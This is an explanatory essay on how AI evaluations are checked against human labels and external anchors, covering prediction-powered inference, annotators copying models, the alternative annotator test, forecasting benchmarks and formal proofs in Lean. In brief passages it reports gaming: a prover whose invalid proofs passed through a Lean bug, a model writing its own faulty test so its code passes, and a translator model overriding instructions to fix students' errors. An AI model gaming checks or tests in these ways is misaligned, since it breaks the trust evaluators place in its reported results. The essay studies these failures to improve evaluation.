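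BIRD's best systems are only one to three percentage points apart, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that errors on this scale make any gap below about five points unreliable. They treat each correction as equally likely to help either system. But a system that had learned the annotators' habits would lose points more consistently, so even a larger gap could be misleading. Systems kept a more similar order between the public development set and the hidden test set than the researchers expected given the noise, which could mean that annotators made the same kinds of error in both. The researchers acknowledge that they may simply have overestimated the noise.

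SALUS was least reliable at detecting errors in the data itself. One question is about how many posts users created on a certain day, but two tables in the database give different numbers. The reference query uses one table, and the question doesn't rule out the other. Across the 298 tasks, SALUS caught 127 of 134 plainly incorrect queries but only four of seven data errors. In those cases, the models and the person who wrote the reference query relied on the same flawed source.

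## Correcting model labels with a small human-labelled sample

Zhou and colleagues could estimate the error rate of the whole BIRD benchmark because people had checked a random sample of its tasks. A random sample can also correct a score based on model labels. A model labels everything, people label a small random sample without help from any model, and the evaluator subtracts the model's average error on that sample from the overall score.

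### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the method for several kinds of estimate, of which an average is the simplest. Let N be the number of items that only the model labels and n the number in the gold sample. Let f be the model's label for an item and Y a person's label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Then

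corrected estimate = average of f over the N items − average of (f − Y) over the n items.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 reviews, 62% of them as positive. People label another 300 random reviews from the same source, 57% of them as positive, while the model labels 63% of those 300 as positive. The model's figure for the 300 reviews is six percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6, or 56%. This is one point below the human figure because the model's labels suggest that the 300 reviews were slightly more positive than the 10,000.

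The uncertainty comes from both sets of items:

variance = (variance of f − Y) / n + (variance of f) / N.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Suppose the model and the people disagree on 14% of the 300 reviews. The variance of f − Y is then 0.14 − 0.06², or about 0.136, and the variance of f is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. Dividing the first by 300 and the second by 10,000, then adding the results, gives a variance of about 0.00048 and a margin of 4.3 percentage points. The 300 human labels alone would give an estimate of 57% with a margin of 5.6 points. To get the same 4.3-point margin without the model, people would have to label about 510 reviews.

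The saving depends on how often the model and the people agree. If they disagreed on more than about 24% of the reviews, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight in both averages. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and 0 ignores the model. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 56.3% and a margin of 4.0 points.

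Bad model labels therefore make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the model's labels are independent of the data used for the correction. A team that rewrites its prompt until the model does well on the 300 gold reviews breaks this condition. The model will look more accurate on those reviews than on the other 10,000, and the team will subtract too little.

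The method can also handle a reference that favours one system, if people check a sample of each system's results. In the earlier example, a faulty key put model A ahead of the more accurate model B. A large human-labelled sample would show that the key overrates A by ten points and underrates B by seven, and correcting both scores would put B ahead.

The method corrects overall figures, such as a score, but not the individual labels in an answer key. An evaluator who has used it to correct a score from 62% to 56% still doesn't know which labels are wrong.

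### Choosing which items people label

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for social scientists, called design-based supervised learning. It lets researchers send some items to people more often than others. Each item gets a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R/π) × (Y − g).

Here g is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and anything else known about the item. R is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researchers choose the item for human labelling. Dividing by π makes each human-labelled item also represent similar items without human labels.

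If the 300 gold reviews had come from among the 10,000, π would be 0.03, so each checked review would represent about 33 reviews. With the model's label as g, the 300 corrections would add up to −18, and dividing by 0.03 gives −600. Spread over 10,000 reviews, that lowers the estimate by six points, from 62% to 56% as before. The average of the corrected labels is right, even though individual ones can look absurd. For example, a review that the model called positive and the human called negative gets about −32.

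Researchers who suspect that the model misreads sarcasm could give sarcastic-looking reviews a higher probability π of being selected for human labelling. They must know every item's π, and none can be zero. The benchmark maintainers who reviewed only disputed answers gave all the undisputed ones a probability of zero, so no weighting could have recovered the errors that the model shared with the answer key.

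Egami and colleagues also show that the correction is needed even when labels are highly accurate. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, they estimated how the labels depended on other characteristics of the documents. Without the correction, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

They then tested the method on 18 datasets. On a misinformation dataset, the open model Flan-UL2 labelled 78% of texts correctly, but its estimate of the share containing misinformation was off by nine percentage points. With 100 human labels, the correction removed this bias, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. Adding the model's labels reduced the error about as much as 35 more human labels would have. For toxic language, where the model labelled only 57% of texts correctly, the gain was equivalent to about four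 more human labels.

### Savings in model evaluation

Evaluators have reported similarly modest savings. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) applied the method to product search at Amazon to estimate the share of a search engine's top four results that were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries alone would have given.

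Those judgements cost $946, but Divekar found that 3,000 queries worked nearly as well as 60,000. This follows from the variance formula, because once N is large, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small gold sample, and more model labels cannot reduce it.

Divekar also used 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgements to rank three versions of a working search system. The model's judgements alone did not separate the versions, because the model overrated all three by a similar amount. The corrected scores did separate them, and a live test with customers confirmed the ranking. This result is encouraging, but a random guess would pick the best of three versions a third of the time.

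Model labels save less human work when the task is to choose which of two chatbot replies is better. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 such comparisons. If the votes were evenly split and there were no ties, the original formula would give a wider margin of error than the human votes alone. Even with the best weight, using GPT-5.2 would save only about 13% of the human votes. The paper proposes training a second program to find the comparisons on which the model and people are likely to agree.

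Better use of human votes would be valuable because the votes can leave a model's rank very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Arena, a website where people vote on models' replies. In October 2026, the votes were compatible with a true rank anywhere from 1 to 29 for the model in first place on Arena's mathematics leaderboard.

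Such websites choose which models to compare partly based on earlier votes, so the votes are not a simple random sample. Sargent and colleagues correct for this as Egami and colleagues do, by dividing by the probability that each comparison was chosen. In simulations, their method let the website favour cheaper comparisons, which cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. They also prove that the website has to keep choosing some comparisons at random unless the model judge is perfect.

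### When people copy the model

The correction fails if some of the gold labels come from the model. Suppose 40% of the labels in the 300-review sample are copied from the model, which is within the range Veselovsky and colleagues estimated for summaries from Mechanical Turk. A copied label always agrees with the model, so it hides any mistake the model made on that review. The table shows the expected results.

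| | No copying | 40% copied |
|---|---|---|
| Model and gold labels disagree | 14% | 8.4% |
| Measured error of the model | 6.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Corrected estimate | 56.0% | 58.4% |
| 95% margin | 4.3 points | 3.4 points |

The evaluator would see no sign of a problem in these figures, because the model seems more accurate than it is and the margin is narrower. If the true share is 56%, a 95% interval would contain it only about 72% of the time.

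A larger sample makes this worse. If 40% of 3,000 gold labels were copied, the estimate would still be about 58.4%, but the margin would shrink to 1.4 points, so the interval would contain the true share only about 8% of the time.

The annotators might instead use a different model from the one being corrected. The estimate would then move 40% of the way from the people's answer to the second model's answer. The evaluator would find the first model's errors only where the second model did not make the same ones.

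### Tests for replacing annotators

Other researchers use a small human-labelled sample to decide whether a model may replace annotators at all. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the others. The paper recommends at least three annotators and usually 50–100 items.

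For each annotator, the researchers calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Because human labels cost more, they then subtract 20 percentage points from the person's figure for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers. The model beats the annotator if its figure is significantly higher than the person's reduced figure, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators.

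Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. For nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The results depended on what the models were asked to judge. In pictures of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

A model can pass the test without being a good judge. When people rated how consistent summaries were with their source texts, they gave the top score 89% of the time. The small model Mistral-7B passed because it also gave the top score very often, although its ratings across the whole dataset barely correlated with people's (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight to prevent this.

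Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass. Omar and colleagues developed a newer version that does not need the same annotators for every item. They found in simulations that even a model labelling at random could pass when people barely agreed. They advise using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

They also checked the test on CIFAR-10H, a set of images with known answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is better evidence for the test than agreement alone, but many tasks that evaluators want models to label have no known answers.

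If one annotator copies the model's answers, the model can pass the original test however bad its labels are. Suppose three people sort items into categories and one of them copies every answer from the model being tested. When the test leaves out one of the two honest annotators, it compares both that person and the model with the copier and the remaining honest annotator. The model always matches the copier. If it also matches the remaining honest annotator, it has a perfect score on that item. If it doesn't, the copier and the remaining honest annotator disagree, so the person left out can match at most one of them. The model therefore never does worse than the person left out on any item, so it beats both honest annotators and passes.

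A model can label as well as a typical annotator and still make most of its mistakes on one party's manifestos or one system's replies. So Calderon and colleagues go too far in writing that researchers can rely on a model's labels once it has passed the test, if those labels will be used to compare groups or systems. The test is a reasonable way to choose a model, but researchers still need the gold sample to correct the result.

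### What the people have to get right

The correction replaces the model's average judgement with that of the human labellers. As the human-labelled sample grows, the estimate approaches the figure they would have produced by labelling everything, whether or not their labels are correct.

First, the gold sample must represent the items to which the evaluator applies the correction. Divekar warns that it can stop doing so over time. If people labelled last year's search queries and shoppers now search for different products, the model's average error may have changed.

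Annotators must also be right on average, and even random mistakes don't always cancel out. Suppose annotators mislabel a random 5% of items. If 56% of reviews are truly positive, they will call 55.4% positive, because their mistakes in each direction nearly cancel out. But if 2% of replies are truly dangerous, they will call 6.8% dangerous, because there are far more harmless replies to mislabel. The corrected estimate would have the same error.

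For some tasks, few people have the skill to judge. Suppose a model judge correctly accepts 60% of a set of difficult proofs, while mathematicians overlook small gaps and accept 70%. The correction would move the estimate from the correct 60% to an incorrect 70%, and labelling more proofs would only narrow the margin of error around 70%. In practice, FrontierMath's first reviewers overlooked many errors that later checks found.

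For tasks with only one available expert, Calderon and colleagues offer a variant of their test that checks whether the model or less skilled annotators agree better with that expert. This helps when one person can judge well, but it treats the expert's mistakes as correct. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the gold labels, and that accurate labels may be impossible to get in some settings.

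## Later events, proofs, experiments and archives as external anchors

A gold sample is only as reliable as the people who label it. Some evaluators therefore look for an external anchor, a source of truth that no model's output can alter. Examples include next month's election result, a machine-checked proof and a laboratory measurement. Even then, a model may have written the question or recorded the answer.

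### Later events

In a forecasting benchmark, systems estimate the probability of a future event, so none can have had access to the answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

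*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compares four leading models' forecasts of the tournament's 104 matches. All four picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. If one model's picks had been used as the answer key, the others would have scored at least about 92%, whether or not those picks were right. The real results exposed the models' shared mistakes, and none of the four had a better Brier score than the betting market.

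Outcomes can also show that a system is better than the people who would otherwise have written the answer key. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws its questions from nine sources. Four are forecasting sites and prediction markets, and five are datasets that a program uses to fill in question templates, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%. GPT-4o-mini discards questions it rates as poor. Wikipedia, one of the five datasets, supplies about a ninth of the questions, because the organisers sample equally from each source. Although a model cannot change the events behind those questions, someone could use one to change the Wikipedia page that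 records them.

Some forecasting questions take years to resolve. Until a question resolves, ForecastBench scores forecasts against the latest crowd forecast or market price on the site that hosts it. A model that copies a market price of 36% has an error of zero while the price stays there. Once the outcome is known, the same forecast has an error of 0.41 if the event happened and 0.13 if it did not.

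Copying also affects scores on settled questions, because forecasters see a market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an unreviewed analysis with published code, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price shown and none demonstrably beat it. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71.

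This complicates the claim in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several AI systems now match the best human forecasters. The institute, which runs the benchmark, also acknowledges that the benchmark's human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those forecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but both objections are reasonable. They concern what the comparison measures, while actual events still determine the correct answers.

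A cofounder of the forecasting company Preseen predicts in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets. If he is right, market prices will largely come from AI, and a model's interim score against them will increasingly measure its agreement with other models.

### When models write the questions and read the outcomes

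In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions from news articles and company forecasts in the autumn of 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up what had happened, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided the cases where they disagreed.

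A human forecaster checked 100 randomly chosen answers and found four errors. Two outcomes were wrong, and two questions should have been void. The Gemini agents alone would not have voided any question, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the question allowed that source. A careful manual check took 13 minutes per question, or about 22 hours for the sample and 325 hours for the whole set.

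Gemini 3 Pro also had the best forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.134 compared with 0.149 for GPT-5. Wrongly recorded outcomes probably explain little of this gap. A model could gain an advantage by misreading a situation in the same way when it forecasts and when it looks up the outcome. But if 2% of outcomes were wrong, the two models' forecasts on those questions would have to differ by almost 40 percentage points, always in Gemini's favour, to produce the whole gap.

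Outcomes take time to arrive, and each provides little information. If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score only 0.01 better than one who says 60%. That gap exceeds the 95% margin of error only with more than 300 independent questions.

Replaying past events is faster than waiting for new ones, but it can leak the answers. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a model to block web pages that reveal the outcome, so the test depends on how reliably the model identifies those pages. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, report that nobody knows how well replayed results agree with live ones. Live tests are also vulnerable, because a fabricated web page can mislead a system that searches for evidence.

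### Formal proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each proof follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents arguments generated by AI. OpenAI's staff helped to formalise the arguments in Lean and take responsibility for their correctness.

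The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." If the translation omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, the statement is false and no system can prove it. If the translation reverses the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", the statement means only that for every point there is one where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because a point can be compared with itself. Current translation programs accept both mistakes.

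In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a proof that something was wrong. These counts are not error rates, because the versions overlap and half of the 398 were improper axioms in one benchmark. A typical source of error is Lean's subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

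Faulty statements can lower or raise scores. After researchers corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, two models that had solved none of them tried again, and one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores. Harmonic's Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems, solved problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was easier than the one Erdős had meant, but nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

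Models often translate the problems into Lean, and their translation errors may depend on errors in the text. *LeanSide* (2026) translated students' proofs step by step, and experts judged the translation unfaithful for 2% of correct steps and 18% of incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student's small error kept the Lean version from compiling, and the program corrected the error despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. Lean's kernel could then accept a step the student had got wrong.

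Checking the translations with another model helps only partly. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known faults in translated problems, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. *M2F* (2026), which translates whole textbooks, relies on people to approve the statements it tests on, because model reviewers may make the same mistakes as the model translator. Approving statements is a good use of an expert's time, since reading a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof.

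Software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean allowed at least three invalid proofs by DeepSeek's prover to pass. Lean's developers have fixed it, but training a model to pass a checker also rewards it for finding such bugs.

### Running code and laboratory measurements

Running a program shows what it does, but somebody has to decide what it should do. A model might write a calendar program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. If it also writes a test that expects 29 days in February 1900, its own program passes and a correct one fails, because 1900 was not a leap year. People write faulty tests too, as the audits of SWE-bench found. The anchor is strongest when the task supplies the test, as in factoring a large number, where anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors.

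A model can affect a laboratory reference when it is used to choose what to measure. Suppose 40 of 1,000 compounds block an enzyme and the laboratory can test only 50. It tests the 50 that model A ranks highest and finds 20 that work. Every measurement is correct, but if a benchmark counts the untested compounds as failures, another model that ranks the other 20 working compounds first gets no credit for them. Testing compounds at random would avoid this bias but find few that work, because 50 random picks from the remaining 950 would contain only about one.

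The measurement also has errors. The dental scans, for example, missed some of the inflammation found in tissue samples. A mistake shared by two models' training data cannot cause such errors, but a model trained on results from the same instrument may learn to reproduce them.

### Private questions and competitions

Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it to a model over the internet. By that rule, a private test of a commercial model works only once. They recommend competitions with a steady supply of new tasks, and they worked at Kaggle, which runs such competitions. Their examples of Kaggle's own failures show how hard it is to keep answers hidden. In one contest, organisers added artificial alien signals to real telescope recordings but generated them at a lower numerical precision, which was enough to distinguish recordings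 with a signal from those without.

Keeping a test private doesn't show who wrote its questions. A specialist paid for original problems could ask a chatbot for both a problem and its solution, and outsiders could not examine either. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, note that private tests make independent verification harder. They propose publishing each question only as the numbers that a model computes when it reads the text. A system could then answer the question, but developers could not train on its wording. MMLU would take up about 3.7 gigabytes in this form. The proposal addresses contamination but would make audits harder, because reviewers could not read the questions to find faulty ones.

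Long answers also require expert grading. First Proof consists of ten research problems written by leading mathematicians. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI attempted all ten and, after experts had commented, considered at least five of its attempts likely to be correct. It had been confident about another that turned out to be wrong, and several were still under review. The problems were independent of the model because people wrote them, but there was still no quick way to score the answers.

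### Text from before late 2022

Steel made after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 contained traces of radioactive fallout, so makers of sensitive radiation detectors looked for older metal. According to *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025), in June 2023 the blogger Matt Rickard compared text written before ChatGPT to this older steel. Researchers use such text as a control when they test detectors of AI-generated text. But it isn't fully independent of the language models, which may have learned its mistakes in training.

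Archival text also needs preparation before use. *Pre-1900 Corpus* is a collection of books and newspapers used to train the model GPT-1900. One newspaper passage contains "Oossack soldier", presumably because scanning software misread "Cossack". Using a language model to correct the scanned text could introduce the model's own wording and errors into a passage dated 1885. Keeping the original page images would let others check the corrections.

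The comparison with steel eventually fails. Lab News' *Epochs of contamination* points out that scientists needed relatively little old steel and that modern steelmaking produces clean metal. Text archives, however, go out of date, and evaluators can replace them only with new text that comes with evidence of how people produced it.

### Recording how people work

Supervising annotators in person is the most direct safeguard. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found far fewer signs of AI agents among people questioned in person than on Mechanical Turk. Supervision is expensive for a whole dataset but affordable for a gold sample. At the speed of the unassisted workers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, one person would need four and a half hours to label 300 items and 150 hours to label 10,000. Supervision cannot remove what annotators already believe, including false claims they have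 read in a chatbot's answers.

A recorded writing history shows each keystroke and pasted passage, as in the editor that Dycke and colleagues built. It is cheaper than supervision, but it doesn't reveal when a writer reads an answer on a phone and types it in. It also collects a lot of private information about how someone works.

Watermarks mark machine-written text instead. A company can make its model favour certain words in a secret pattern that a matching detector recognises. This works only if companies cooperate, and rewriting can remove the pattern. If 70% of the machine-written text in a collection came from watermarked models and the pattern survived in 80% of that, even a perfect detector would find only 56% of the machine-written text. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

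Content credentials are signed records, attached to a file, that can state who made the file and with which tools. They are good evidence that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but they cannot show that the signer came up with the words. A website may also remove them when someone uploads the file.

### Which subjects have anchors

Mathematics and programming have the strongest anchors, because a machine can check an answer without relying on any model's output. People still have to check that the statement being proved or the test being run is the right one. Elections, prices and sports results also provide clear outcomes, though later and with more noise.

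Outcomes are much less helpful for questions about what an action would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* asks how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. After the election, forecasters can observe the market only under the actual winner. Similarly, a biopsy may settle whether a tumour was malignant, but a patient's recovery does not show whether the treatment was necessary. Randomised trials can answer that for groups of patients, but not for individual decisions.

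In history, a dated document can settle when a treaty was signed, but rarely why a government fell. New historical evidence turns up by chance and not in time for a benchmark. In matters of taste, people's responses are the subject, so no later event could show that most readers were wrong to prefer one story. Philosophers disagree about whether ethical questions have answers independent of what people think, but no experiment supplies those answers. In these subjects, an evaluator has to know that the judgements came from people.

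### Whether to fund human-only reference sets

*The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* argues that content from before ChatGPT could become the media's most valuable asset. The case for funding human-only reference sets is similar. Funders would pay people to write and label new material under supervision, store it with records of how they worked, and keep part of it secret. Without such sets, evaluators would have no recent human-written text for measuring a detector's false positive rate, and no way to check whether model judges' ratings of style still match people's.

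Others trust outcomes. Bosse and colleagues call forecasting a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence". Sculley and colleagues would replace fixed benchmarks with repeatable procedures that keep producing new tasks. On this view, the money used to preserve human answers would be better spent on experiments and new questions, because old answers leak, go out of date and contain human mistakes.

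The argument from outcomes is persuasive for mathematics, code and short-term forecasts. Calling forecasting ungameable is an overstatement, though, given how much ForecastBench's baseline models gained from seeing the market price. Forecasting skill is also a poor guide to whether a model writes good poetry or gives humane advice. Evaluating those abilities requires human judgements, but a few thousand supervised items for each would help considerably, because evaluators can use them to correct a much larger number of model labels.

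Evaluators who delay also lose the chance to collect some kinds of evidence. They can write new mathematics problems at any time, but in 2036 nobody will be able to collect the judgements of people in 2026, who grew up before most of what they read could have come from a model.
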